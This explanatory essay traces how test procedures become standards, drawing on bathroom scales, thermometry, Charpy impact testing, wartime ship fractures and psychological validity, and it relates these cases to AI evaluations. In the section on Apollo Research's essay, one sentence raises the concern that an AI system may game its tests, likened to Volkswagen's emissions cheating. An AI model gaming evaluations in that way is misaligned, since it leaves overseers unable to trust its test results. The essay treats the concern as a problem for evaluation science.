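# How measurements mature into standards: from exploratory benchmarks to tests that industry and law can rely on

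## What separates an exploratory measure from a standard

Governments ban products, companies release AI models and judges decide lawsuits based partly on test results. Many of these tests began as research tools. Someone wanted to compare two steels, patients or computer programs, worked out a procedure that gave a number, and published it. A few of those procedures later became standards that contracts and regulations cite by name, but courts and regulators have sometimes relied on others that were not ready.

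People in thermometry, car safety, psychology, medicine, toxicology and forensic science have long asked when someone may act on a test result in this way. The question is newer in AI, where companies promised to tie safety decisions to test results while researchers were still arguing about how to run the tests.

### The basic terms, on a bathroom scale

A measure is a procedure that assigns a number or category to a property of a thing, such as stepping on a bathroom scale and reading the display. The procedure matters as much as the device, since shoes, flooring and foot position can shift the reading. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the reference dictionary for the science of measurement, defines a measurement procedure as a detailed description that an operator can usually work from.

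Yorkin, Spaccarotella and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and consistency of weights provided by home bathroom scales*, tested 61 scales that people brought from home. They loaded each scale with certified weights between 10 and 110 kg, then repeated the test. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, which ASTM (2013), a standards organisation, specifies as the same method, operator and equipment, on identical items, within a short time. The scales had good repeatability, as the two rounds differed on average by about 0.11 kg for every 45 kg of load.

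A scale can give repeatable readings and still be wrong. The dial scales read anywhere from −0.45 to 7.9 kg when empty on arrival, and an owner who never zeroes the dial will get about the same wrong weight every morning. Even after the researchers zeroed them, the 18 dial scales averaged 49.1 kg for a 50 kg weight.

Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories run the same test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) uses the word more broadly, for agreement under any changed conditions, and requires reports of it to specify what changed, such as the observer, instrument, place or time. Yorkin and colleagues changed little besides the instrument, because one team did all the weighing in one location. In an interlaboratory study, several teams would test the same samples using the same instructions, and the spread of their results would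 also reflect differences in how the teams work.

The certified weights served as a reference material, a sample with a certified value that people use to check or calibrate instruments. According to IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), a glossary from a body that accredits laboratories, an authoritative body must document the value and its uncertainty for the value to be certified. Without the weights, the researchers could have found that the scales disagreed, but not which ones were wrong.

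Many newer scales also display body fat. They measure electrical impedance from one foot to the other, then use a formula to estimate fat for the whole body from that reading and the person's height, weight and age. Manufacturers do not disclose the formulas, which differ between models. Frija-Masson, Mullaert and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Smart Scales on Weight and Body Composition*, compared three models with a hospital x-ray scan, using about 50 patients for each. The median error for weight was 0.3 kg or less. The three models underestimated fat by a median of 2.2, 4.4 and 3.7 kg, and for the third, the middle half of the errors ranged from 8 kg too low to 0.3 kg too high.

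Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. The bathroom scale has it for weight but largely lacks it for fat, which was easy to see by comparison with the x-ray scan. Researchers have no such scan for intelligence, anxiety or the honesty of an AI model, so they have to build the case for validity indirectly.

Predictive validity is how well test results forecast an outcome outside the test. Frija-Masson and colleagues cite research in which the variability of people's weight early in a diet predicted how much they later lost. A test can predict an outcome even when nobody is sure what it measures, and it can also fail to predict one when what it measures is well understood.

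A threshold is a test result at which a rule or policy requires some action. How good a measure has to be depends on the decision it is used for and where the threshold for that decision lies. Most of the scales that Yorkin and colleagues tested were within about 0.9 kg of the true load. An error of that size hardly matters for an adult, because it takes an error of roughly 2.7 kg to shift body mass index by one unit. But it can move a very young child into a different percentile for their age, and a doctor who acts on percentiles would then be acting on the scale's error.

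Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of technical terms, gives the international definition of a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard for testing bathroom scales would specify the floor, the loads, the zeroing and the number of repeats, so that a manufacturer and a regulator would run the same test without having to consult each other. Here the word means the agreed written method, although metrologists also call a calibrated weight a standard and lawyers speak of standards of conduct.

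In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An evaluation, or "eval", is any organised test of a system's abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and a benchmark is one kind. These terms have been used loosely. Apollo Research, which works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), told NIST in written comments that few authoritative definitions existed, and defined evaluations as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems".

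### Three stages, and the comparison with aviation

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (January 2024) is the best-known account of how AI evaluations might come to deserve legal weight. The essay describes a case in which a test result stops a company from deploying a system, at great cost, and the company sues. Apollo thought the evaluations of the time would not survive scrutiny in court.

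Their evidence was mostly about prompts, the text that a tester gives a language model. They cited one finding that small changes in prompt formatting had moved the scores of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points, and another, from the AI company Anthropic, that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) or adding a space could shift accuracy by about 5 points. They also described competing results on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini Ultra had just taken the record from OpenAI's GPT-4 with a new prompting technique. When testers instead sampled 32 answers from each model and took the majority vote, GPT-4 was still ahead. Days later, a technique from Microsoft slightly exceeded Gemini Ultra's score. Which model ranked higher depended on how skilfully testers had done the elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. A poor score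 might therefore mean only that nobody had yet found the right prompt.

The authors wrote that most scientific and engineering fields go through a similar cycle. A new field has few or no agreed practices, and researchers try out procedures and define basic terms. Aviation was at this stage at the beginning of the twentieth century, when pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably.

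In a maturing field, academics, companies, auditors, policymakers and civil society informally agree on norms, but these norms can't yet support comprehensive laws. The authors place aviation at this stage from roughly 1920 to 1950, and mention the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944.

A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence. The authors call it "ready for law", meaning that people widely agree on the test techniques and the consequences of any particular result are well defined. They date aviation's maturity to after about 1960, once statistical analysis supported its safety standards and regulators enforced detailed rules.

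The label only partly fits the dates. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act more than thirty years before the point at which Apollo Research counts aviation as ready for law. The word "comprehensive" leaves room for narrower laws before then, but by Apollo's own chronology, legislators did not wait for the field to mature.

The more useful part of the essay is a list of questions that a mature field should be able to answer about its tests:

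1. What exactly does the evaluation measure, and do people agree that this is a good way to measure it?
2. How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover? A test with one prompt and no paraphrases covers almost nothing.
3. How well do the results hold up under different conditions and in other contexts?
4. How can testers make results more replicable, so that a rerun gives the same answer?
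5. Does the evaluation support a statistical guarantee, such as a bad outcome being less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use?
6. How accurately do results on current systems predict the properties of future ones?

The first question is about construct validity, the fourth is mainly about repeatability, and the last is about one form of predictive validity. The statistical guarantee requires many trials. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure, the data support a failure rate below *p* with 95% confidence only when (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For *p* = 1/10,000, that takes about 30,000 trials. The trials must also be a fair sample of normal use, which is hard even to describe for a chatbot used by millions of people.

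None of the six questions is specifically about whether different laboratories agree, although much of the history of physical testing was spent on that problem. The questions also don't cover whether the system, or the company that built it, is trying to pass. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024), written seven weeks later, starts with this second problem, using the example of Volkswagen cars that cut their emissions only during laboratory tests.

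### Objections at the time

When the essay appeared, the readers who discussed it challenged its aircraft comparison most strongly. One argued that an aircraft is safe because engineers know the conditions it will meet, design for those and keep it within them. A few variables, such as temperature, humidity, pressure and speed, capture most of what matters, whereas the situations in which people use language models differ along far more dimensions. The authors agreed that aircraft are simpler, but thought that evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation, and might learn by trying that there was too much of it. They hoped for claims that state their limits, such as that a wing's material breaks on average once in ten million flight miles within a given temperature range. The critic instead proposed restricting the settings where an AI system operates and collecting evidence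 of safety in those, which is closer to what aviation does.

A related complaint was that the two fields need opposite guarantees. An airline needs to know that a plane can fly at least a certain distance. Someone testing an AI model for dangerous abilities needs to know that it cannot do something, whatever prompt or tool a user tries, and no number of failed attempts proves that. The critic of the aircraft comparison thought policy could often do without such proof, because one convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability is reason enough to act. The authors replied that they cared about demonstrations as well as upper limits. They added that if a company runs every available evaluation and finds nothing, people will be reassured, however carefully the testers warn against it. This reply seems right, at least where permission to deploy depends on not failing the test.

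The same critic also felt that the authors focused more on the field's structure, standards and influence on policy than on its knowledge. The critic argued that the possible standards depend on what language models turn out to be like, which we find out by getting better at predicting things about them, and that copying the safety practices of older industries could distract from that. The authors answered that they wanted a scientific field first, with policy drawing on its findings, and that the essay would have done more harm than good if readers came away thinking the aim was standardised numbers to show to important people. Another reader would have preferred a narrower call, for a science of capability tests (what a model can do) or of tests of whether a model refuses dangerous actions. This reader thought propensity tests in general (what a model tends to do) were too broad a category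 to have a science of their own. The authors agreed that such categories needed separate work, but said that a tester needs some reason for confidence in every kind of test.

The remaining objection was that AI evaluation was not new. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter for researchers in the area, applauded the initiative but raised concerns about "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". The essay concedes part of this. It credits researchers on fairness and bias with years of evaluation work, says benchmarks have been bound up with machine learning since its infancy, and calls only the testing of language models for dangerous capabilities very young. Later work still supports the complaint. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) found that several traditions of AI evaluation had often developed in isolation, with conflicting terminology,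 and had overlooked one another's contributions. If so, "nascent" describes some of these communities much better than others.

Since then the field has moved towards the informal norms of the middle stage. NIST opened a draft of recommended practices to public comment until March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers only automated evaluations.

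The three stages remain an analogy. The authors say that most fields follow them, but give dates only for aviation. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) also draws on the history of other fields, and stresses that sciences keep refining their instruments after they begin using them, which the three stages leave in the background. One early reader of Apollo's essay raised the possibility that a field may look mature, with everyone agreed on the method, and still be missing something that only a later breakthrough reveals. The three stages don't account for this. We can use the older fields to test the analogy on that point, and on whether law really comes last.

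## Thermometers and impact tests, 1700s to 1960s: making instruments agree

Yorkin and colleagues could tell which bathroom scales were wrong by putting certified weights on them. Early thermometer makers could see that two thermometers disagreed, but they had no certified reference for a temperature such as 50 degrees to show which was wrong. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how they made progress anyway. Engineers who tested steel with swinging pendulums later had much the same problem, and needed about sixty years to get their machines to agree.

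### Thermometers without an outside standard

Suppose someone fills one glass tube with mercury, another with alcohol and a third with water, marks the level in each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees. The tubes agree at 0 and 100, but not in between. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26, according to a table of Chang's in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture slides on his book of the same name.

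To find out which tube is right, we would have to know how each liquid expands with heat. If *X* is the temperature and *Y* the height of the liquid, a thermometer relies on some law *X* = *f*(*Y*). An experimenter can check *f* only by comparing heights with true temperatures, which can come only from a thermometer that somebody already trusts. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). A better theory of heat doesn't solve this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, nobody can apply a theory about temperature to real objects before choosing a way to measure temperature. Simply declaring one liquid the standard would treat the choice as arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists have usually chosen their standards on evidence and replaced them when they found better ones.

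The marks at 0 and 100 also needed work. A fixed point is a temperature that anyone can reproduce. According to NYU, eighteenth-century candidates included the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and the point at which wax congeals. Even the boiling point of water was less fixed than people hoped. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed seven people to resolve the problem. They found that thermometers from the best makers differed by 2 to 3°F at the boiling point, according to the University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry*. They recommended a standard air pressure and told users to submerge the whole thermometer in the water or its steam, so that the mercury in the stem would be as hot as the mercury in the bulb.

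Two members of the committee disagreed about whether to use boiling water or its steam as the fixed point. Henry Cavendish thought steam was more exact, because the temperature of the boiling water varied with circumstances. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, couldn't see why steam should be any steadier, according to the University of Cambridge's account of their letters. Yet his own experiments showed how much the water's temperature could vary. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes De Luc shaking a flask for four weeks to drive out the dissolved air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Steam at standard pressure turned out to be the more reliable reference. The fixed point was therefore defined partly by a procedure, which specified the vessel, the pressure and the position of the thermometer.

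De Luc also tried to settle which liquid made the best thermometer. If you mix equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees in an insulated vessel, the mixture ought to be at 50, and a good thermometer should read that. De Luc tested a series of mixtures and published the results in 1772. He used a scale on which water boils at 80. Where the calculated temperature was 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

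The calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water was of little use for finding the true mean temperature until someone had settled this. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while a rival theory held by the French scientist René-Just Haüy implied that they were cooler. An experimenter would have needed a thermometer already known to be accurate to decide between them, so De Luc's test was still circular.

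In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied something that shouldn't matter, without trying to show that any of them gave the true temperature. Chang calls this agreement comparability. For mercury thermometers, Regnault varied the glass. At a point where an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. For air thermometers, which use the pressure of trapped air, he varied the density of the air. Two of them, with pressures of about 763 and 583 mm of mercury at the freezing point, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

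This test assumes only that an object has one temperature at a time. If two instruments of the same type give different readings in the same situation, at least one of them is wrong, even if we don't know which. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside the air thermometer to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. This was defensible because the tubes held little air, and because a badly wrong correction would have made the final readings disagree.

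But comparability can only rule out types of thermometer. As NYU points out, Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature, and the tests stopped at around 340°C. A thermometer containing another gas drifted almost 3 degrees from the air thermometer. If two types had both passed the test but disagreed with each other, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, a process of "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one" (as quoted in NYU's slides), in pursuit of aims such as precision or consistency. People use what they have, knowing that it is imperfect, to build something that can correct it. For example, they trusted their sense of hot and cold enough to build the first crude instruments, and then trusted the instruments when the two conflicted.

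A problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced shows how this can work. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. Ideally the vessel would start at the mixture's temperature, but that was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, then bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating. Each round reduces the error, so the first guess doesn't have to be right.

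Philosophers still disagree about what such a process achieves. Chang says that we cannot judge progress by closeness to the truth, because we have no independent access to it. Isaac (2018), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that the procedures settle on stable values because something in the world constrains them, so successful measurement gives us limited but true knowledge. Either way, people can test whether instruments agree without first settling that question. The engineers in the next case took roughly the same view.

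### A pendulum and a notched bar

A steel bar that withstands a slow pull may still snap under a sudden blow. Nineteenth-century engineers tested for this by dropping weights on rails, axles and pipes. In 1898 the American engineer Silas Bent Russell complained that existing machines could show only whether a piece had broken. He built one that measured the energy needed to break the piece, according to *The History and Importance of Impact Testing* (Siewert, Manahan and colleagues, 1999).

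The machine was a heavy pendulum. The operator raised it to a known height and released it. At the bottom of its swing it broke the bar and carried on up the other side, but it didn't rise as high as it started because breaking the bar had used some of its energy. For a pendulum of mass *m* that falls from height *h*₁ and rises to *h*₂, the energy lost is *mg*(*h*₁ − *h*₂), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 kg pendulum that ends its swing 10 cm lower than it began has lost about 20 joules.

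Georges Charpy, a French researcher, credited Russell with the invention in 1901 and then spent more than a decade trying to standardise it. After 1906 he chaired the impact-testing work of the International Association for Testing Materials, whose members argued about whether the results would ever be reproducible enough for a standard.

They had reason to doubt it. The difference in height measures all the energy the pendulum loses, including energy lost to friction in the bearings and to shaking the frame if the machine isn't bolted down firmly. A tough bar can also deform around the edges of a wide striker (the part of the pendulum that hits it), which takes extra energy. Two machines of the same design could therefore give different numbers for the same steel, and designs varied widely. Manufacturers sold machines with falling weights, pendulums and flywheels, and in 1907 the German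 testing association adopted yet another design.

The bar mattered as much as the machine. A smooth bar of ductile steel often bends under the blow without breaking, so there is no breaking energy to record. In 1892 a researcher named Le Chatelier began notching the bars and found that some steels that bent when smooth snapped when notched. A notch concentrates stress in one place, as a sharp corner or a bad weld does in a real structure. Notching therefore made the test more relevant and gave more bars a definite result.

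It also made the test much more sensitive to workmanship. *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) describes a set of bars whose notches a workshop accidentally cut 0.008 inches (0.2 mm) too shallow. At 30°F, just below freezing, these bars absorbed an average of 15.9 foot-pounds, 56% more than the 10.2 absorbed by correctly cut bars from the same plate, although the area of steel left to break was the same.

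Charpy's colleagues also had to agree on the size of the bar. The smaller of two popular versions was 10 mm square, with supports 40 mm apart, and the larger was three times as big in every dimension. Supporters of the large bar argued that it sampled more of the steel, so the results would scatter less, and that workshops would struggle to cut the fine notch the small bar needed. The committee accepted some loss of precision and chose the small bar, because it needed a cheaper, more compact machine and because many structures were too thin to cut a large bar from.

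Siewert and colleagues also credit shrouds, which are guards fitted close to the supports to keep broken pieces away from the pendulum. Without them, the halves of a hard bar can fly back into the pendulum or jam against it, and the energy of those collisions adds to the measured toughness.

ASTM began drafting a standard in 1923, after surveying 64 American laboratories, and published it in 1933 as E 23. The committee labelled it "tentative" because members knew that many details affected the results, but they didn't have enough data to set limits for them. One such detail was the radius of the striker's edge. In 1940 the committee looked at the radii used in Britain (0.57 mm) and France (2 mm) and chose 8 mm, but nobody recorded why. The international standard has since recognised both 2 mm and 8 mm strikers, so a careful report still has to specify which one the laboratory used.

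### The wartime ship fractures

Few purchase contracts required impact tests until the Second World War, when American ships started breaking. In January 1943 a tanker moored in Portland, Oregon, split in half, and in March the same thing happened to another tanker sailing off New York. A Navy board studied 4,694 welded merchant ships in service between February 1942 and March 1946, and found fractures that needed repair in 970 of them. In eight cases the crew had to abandon ship. The board's figures cover several types of ship, although the failures are usually associated with Liberty ships, a mass-produced type of cargo vessel. By the board's count, cracks were common but losses were rare, whereas NIST (2023) writes that many of the Liberty ships sent into the cold Atlantic sank.

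In November 1943 the Coast Guard ordered that samples of fractured plates from ships under repair go to the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. By July 1947 the Bureau had steel from 60 ships, and Williams and Ellinger reported on plates from 48 of them. A herringbone pattern on the broken edges pointed back to where the crack had begun, so they could sort the plates into those where a fracture started, those it ran right through, and those where it stopped.

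They cut Charpy bars from each plate, cooled or warmed them in a bath, and usually broke four at each temperature. Steel absorbs less energy when it is cold, so each plate's curve of absorbed energy rose with temperature. They took the temperature at which the curve crossed 15 foot-pounds, about 20 joules, as the plate's transition temperature, and regarded the steel as brittle below it.

Among plates less than three-quarters of an inch thick, the transition temperature averaged 112°F (44°C) in plates where fractures had started and 53°F (12°C) in plates where they had stopped. For thicker plates, the difference was 27°F. Every plate where a fracture had started had a transition temperature of at least 69°F, except one cracked by an underwater explosion. Most of the ships had cracked at between 30 and 40°F, well within the brittle range of those plates.

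The other tests did not separate the groups. Most of the plates would probably have passed the tests buyers required, a slow pull and a cold bend, and no single chemical element explained the difference. Shipbuilders and steelmakers had agreed on tests with numerical limits, but those tests gave almost no warning. One of Apollo Research's early readers raised this possibility, that a field could agree on its methods and still be missing something.

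This was mostly a comparison among fractured plates, because those were what the repair yards removed, though later accounts sometimes describe it as a comparison of fractured plates with sound ones. The best exception is a pair of neighbouring plates in one ship, where the crack began in a faulty weld between them and ran through only one. At the temperature of the accident, the broken plate absorbed 13.0 foot-pounds and the unbroken one 25.4. The unbroken plate also had the lowest transition temperature of any ship plate tested.

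The groups overlapped, and Williams and Ellinger acknowledged the scatter. Nobody knew the forces on each plate when it failed, or how much the surrounding structure had supported it. I think the evidence is still strong for such uncontrolled data, because the same ordering appeared in thick and thin plates, and in both the transition temperatures and the energies.

The figure of 15 foot-pounds was a sensible, cautious convention, and the ship data did not point to it specifically. Siewert and colleagues write that the Bureau's work established it as a minimum toughness, but Williams and Ellinger themselves called it a reasonable value based on experience in the field and noted that the American code for boilers already used it. Their data gave it some support, because at 70°F no plate in which a fracture had started under normal conditions absorbed more than 15.2 foot-pounds. But at the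 temperatures where the ships failed, the plates that had stopped a fracture averaged only 11.0 foot-pounds if thick and 12.2 if thin, so a rule requiring 15 at those temperatures would have rejected the average plate that stopped a fracture.

The remedies cut fractures from more than 130 a month in March 1944 to fewer than 5 in March 1946, even as the fleet grew from 2,600 ships to 4,400. It is impossible to say how much of the drop was due to impact requirements for steel, because the authorities changed the design and welding of the ships at the same time. They also fitted riveted straps that stopped cracks from spreading, and Williams and Ellinger considered these straps very effective.

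### Certified bars and master machines

Once contracts depended on the test, a machine that read too high could pass brittle steel. By 1948 many users thought results still varied too much between machines. Inspectors checked the machines' dimensions and alignment, but machines that passed still gave different results. McCowan, Siewert and Vigliotti (2003), in *Charpy Verification Program*, explain that the cause was often an interaction between the machine's parts and the bar that appeared only when the machine broke the bar.

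The solution was to have every machine break bars of known toughness. D. E. Driscoll, at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal, proposed that a machine should agree with the Arsenal's own to within 1 foot-pound (1.4 joules) or 5%, and tested machines from industry against this limit. At the low-energy level, only one machine met the 1 foot-pound limit on its first attempt. After repairs, all but two of the machines could pass. Driscoll's results, published in 1955, changed the debate about the test by showing that most of the variation came from worn or badly installed machines and careless procedure, rather than from the method itself, as sceptics had claimed.

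ASTM made the check compulsory in 1964. In those early years, 44% of machines failed the first time they were checked. By the late 1990s, after owners had repaired the good machines and scrapped the bad ones, the failure rate was between 7% and 12%, depending on the energy level. Siewert and colleagues place the impact test's change from research tool to broadly usable standard between about 1900 and 1960.

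Today a laboratory buys a set of five reference bars, breaks them and sends the results to NIST, which took over the programme from the Army in 1989. NIST compares the average with the certified value and issues a letter that auditors accept. NIST says it ships about 2,000 sets a year.

The certified value comes from three master machines in Boulder, Colorado, all ordinary commercial models. McCowan and colleagues state that the average of the three is correct "by our own definition". There is no independent value to check it against, because the energy needed to break a bar in this way is defined only by this kind of machine and procedure. Much as Regnault did, the staff therefore compare each master machine with the other two and investigate when one drifts. That comparison would miss a drift shared by all three, so they also test control bars and track the average results that customers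 send in. McCowan and colleagues admit that the approach has shortcomings, but report that it had stayed stable for twelve years.

Formal rules come last in Apollo Research's three stages, but impact testing had them early. French construction standards seem to have included impact tests before the First World War, and the American boiler code had its 15 foot-pound minimum by the 1940s, well before anyone had to prove that a testing machine was accurate. For years, some buyers must have rejected good steel, or accepted bad steel, because of inaccurate machines. The stakes have since grown, as nuclear operators use Charpy bars to track how radiation makes a reactor vessel brittle. By 1999 the US regulator had shut down one plant because of the trend in such data.

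Some parts of the impact test matured more slowly than others. Since the 1920s researchers have fitted strikers with strain gauges, which record the force throughout the blow as well as the total energy. In 2018 there was still no international agreement on the shape of these strikers or the position of the gauges.

### How far two laboratories may differ

A machine's owner can use a limit such as 1.4 joules to check whether the machine passes, but a buyer and a seller who have tested the same steel need to know how large a difference between their results is normal. They can learn this from an interlaboratory study, in which the organiser sends each laboratory several bars from one batch. Toxicologists later adopted this design for safety tests, and government institutes have begun to imitate it in joint tests of AI models.

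Each result is the sum of the average for that steel, an offset that belongs to the laboratory, and a random error that changes from bar to bar. Let *s*ᵣ be the standard deviation of the random error, which measures repeatability, and *s*_L the standard deviation of the offsets. If the two are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to the reproducibility variance:

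*s*_R² = *s*_L² + *s*ᵣ²

The organiser averages the variances within each laboratory to get *s*ᵣ². If each laboratory tests *n* bars, the variance of the laboratories' averages is *s*_L² + *s*ᵣ²/*n*, so subtracting *s*ᵣ²/*n* leaves *s*_L².

Two single results from the same laboratory share an offset. Subtracting one from the other cancels it, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*ᵣ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Since 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8, two results from one laboratory should differ by less than 2.8 × *s*ᵣ in 95% of cases. For results from two different laboratories, the limit is 2.8 × *s*_R.

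Suppose the within-laboratory standard deviation is 2 joules and the between-laboratory standard deviation is 5 joules. Then *s*_R is √(25 + 4), or about 5.4 joules. Two results from one laboratory should differ by less than 5.6 joules, and two from different laboratories by less than 15.1. If a contract requires 20 joules, and the steel mill measures 26 but its customer measures 17, neither has necessarily made a mistake. A 9-joule difference between two results from one laboratory would be a reason to stop and check the machine.

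A Charpy test destroys the bar, so no laboratory can test the same bar twice, and *s*ᵣ always includes real differences between bars. To keep these differences small, NIST buys its reference steel as a single furnace batch that the mill has melted twice under vacuum, and takes each trial lot from one position in the ingot.

The mill and its customer can also use the formula to see what would help. If each breaks three bars and reports the average, the random variation shrinks, and the limit within one laboratory falls from 5.6 joules to 3.2. The limit between laboratories falls only from 15.1 to 14.4, because averaging doesn't reduce the offsets. If they instead use reference bars to find and repair faults in their machines, and this cuts the between-laboratory deviation from 5 joules to 1, the between-laboratory limit for single results falls to 6.3.

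## Psychological tests, 1950s to 1970s: showing that a test measures what it claims

A psychological test can give consistent scores without measuring what it claims to measure. If two clinics give the same patients the same anxiety questionnaire and get nearly identical scores, both probably run the test properly, but the questionnaire may still measure how willing people are to complain, or how well they read. Impact testers largely avoided this problem because their kind of machine defines the quantity. When two steel laboratories disagree, they can break bars from the same batch and look for the fault in a machine. Psychologists, however, can't define anxiety as the score on one questionnaire if they want to know how an anxious person will behave at work or in hospital.

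Until about 1950, psychologists mostly treated validity as a statistic showing whether test scores lined up with some other measure, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. An employer might compare scores on a clerical test with the number of errors each clerk later made. Psychologists call such an outcome a criterion. The method works when everyone accepts the criterion, but nobody had an accepted one for anxiety.

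### How random error hides a relationship

Even a good criterion can make a good test look bad. Suppose each score is the sum of a true score and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. It is closely related to repeatability, but it also depends on who takes the test, because the same random error makes up more of the variance in a group whose true scores are very similar.

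Random errors make both sets of scores more spread out. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, which is the extent to which the two sets rise and fall together. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the errors shrink it. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, published the resulting formula in 1904:

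*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.63. A researcher who doesn't know this might discard a useful test because the supervisors' ratings used to check it were unreliable.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing 0.38 by 0.63 to recover the true correlation of 0.6. This is risky when the two tests share a source of error. If people fill in both questionnaires on the same day, their mood may push both scores in the same direction, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

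### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Some members were considering tests such as the Rorschach, in which a psychologist interprets what a person sees in inkblots, and they needed a kind of validity that did not depend on a single criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the members, explains this idea in more detail and describes four ways to validate a test. Psychologists can compare scores with a later outcome (predictive validity) or with one measured at the same time (concurrent validity). They can show that the questions fairly sample the tasks they care about (content validity). The fourth, construct validity, applies when no outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality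 being tested. A construct is an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that psychologists assume people have and that affects their scores.

In the paper's invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the test's author says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead.

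The author therefore needs more evidence. Scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.55 with how badly students think while receiving painful electric shocks. Scores are highest in patients diagnosed with an anxiety state and lowest in those diagnosed as psychopathic. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, so ambition is unlikely to explain them.

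Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour. The network gives the construct its meaning. Psychologists in 1955 knew few of the laws involving anxiety, so by this account they did not yet know precisely what anxiety was.

A test can eventually replace the criterion that first justified it. Psychologists kept Alfred Binet's intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would have trusted an IQ score of 135 over three teachers who complained that the child was stupid, and would have asked what was misleading the teachers. They compared this to the way people came to trust thermometers over the sense of touch. The comparison slightly overstates the case for intelligence tests. Cronbach and Meehl could cite the nearly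 constant melting points measured with thermometers and a physical theory of why mercury expands, but they gave no comparable evidence for the IQ score.

They also thought researchers should estimate how valid a test is, rather than declare it valid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then creativity accounts for at most 84% of the reliable variance and, tentatively, at least 36%.

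### Several traits by several methods

Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the network was useful as theory but didn't give researchers a procedure. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They started by observing that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. This implausibly high correlation suggested that raters who liked a teacher gave high marks for everything.

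Researchers can separate the two influences by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. In this invented table, a company measures its employees' diligence and patience with a questionnaire and with supervisors' ratings. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Diligence, questionnaire | Patience, questionnaire | Diligence, supervisor | Patience, supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
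| Diligence, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Patience, questionnaire | 0.40 | (0.80) | | |
| Diligence, supervisor | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Patience, supervisor | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | (0.70) |

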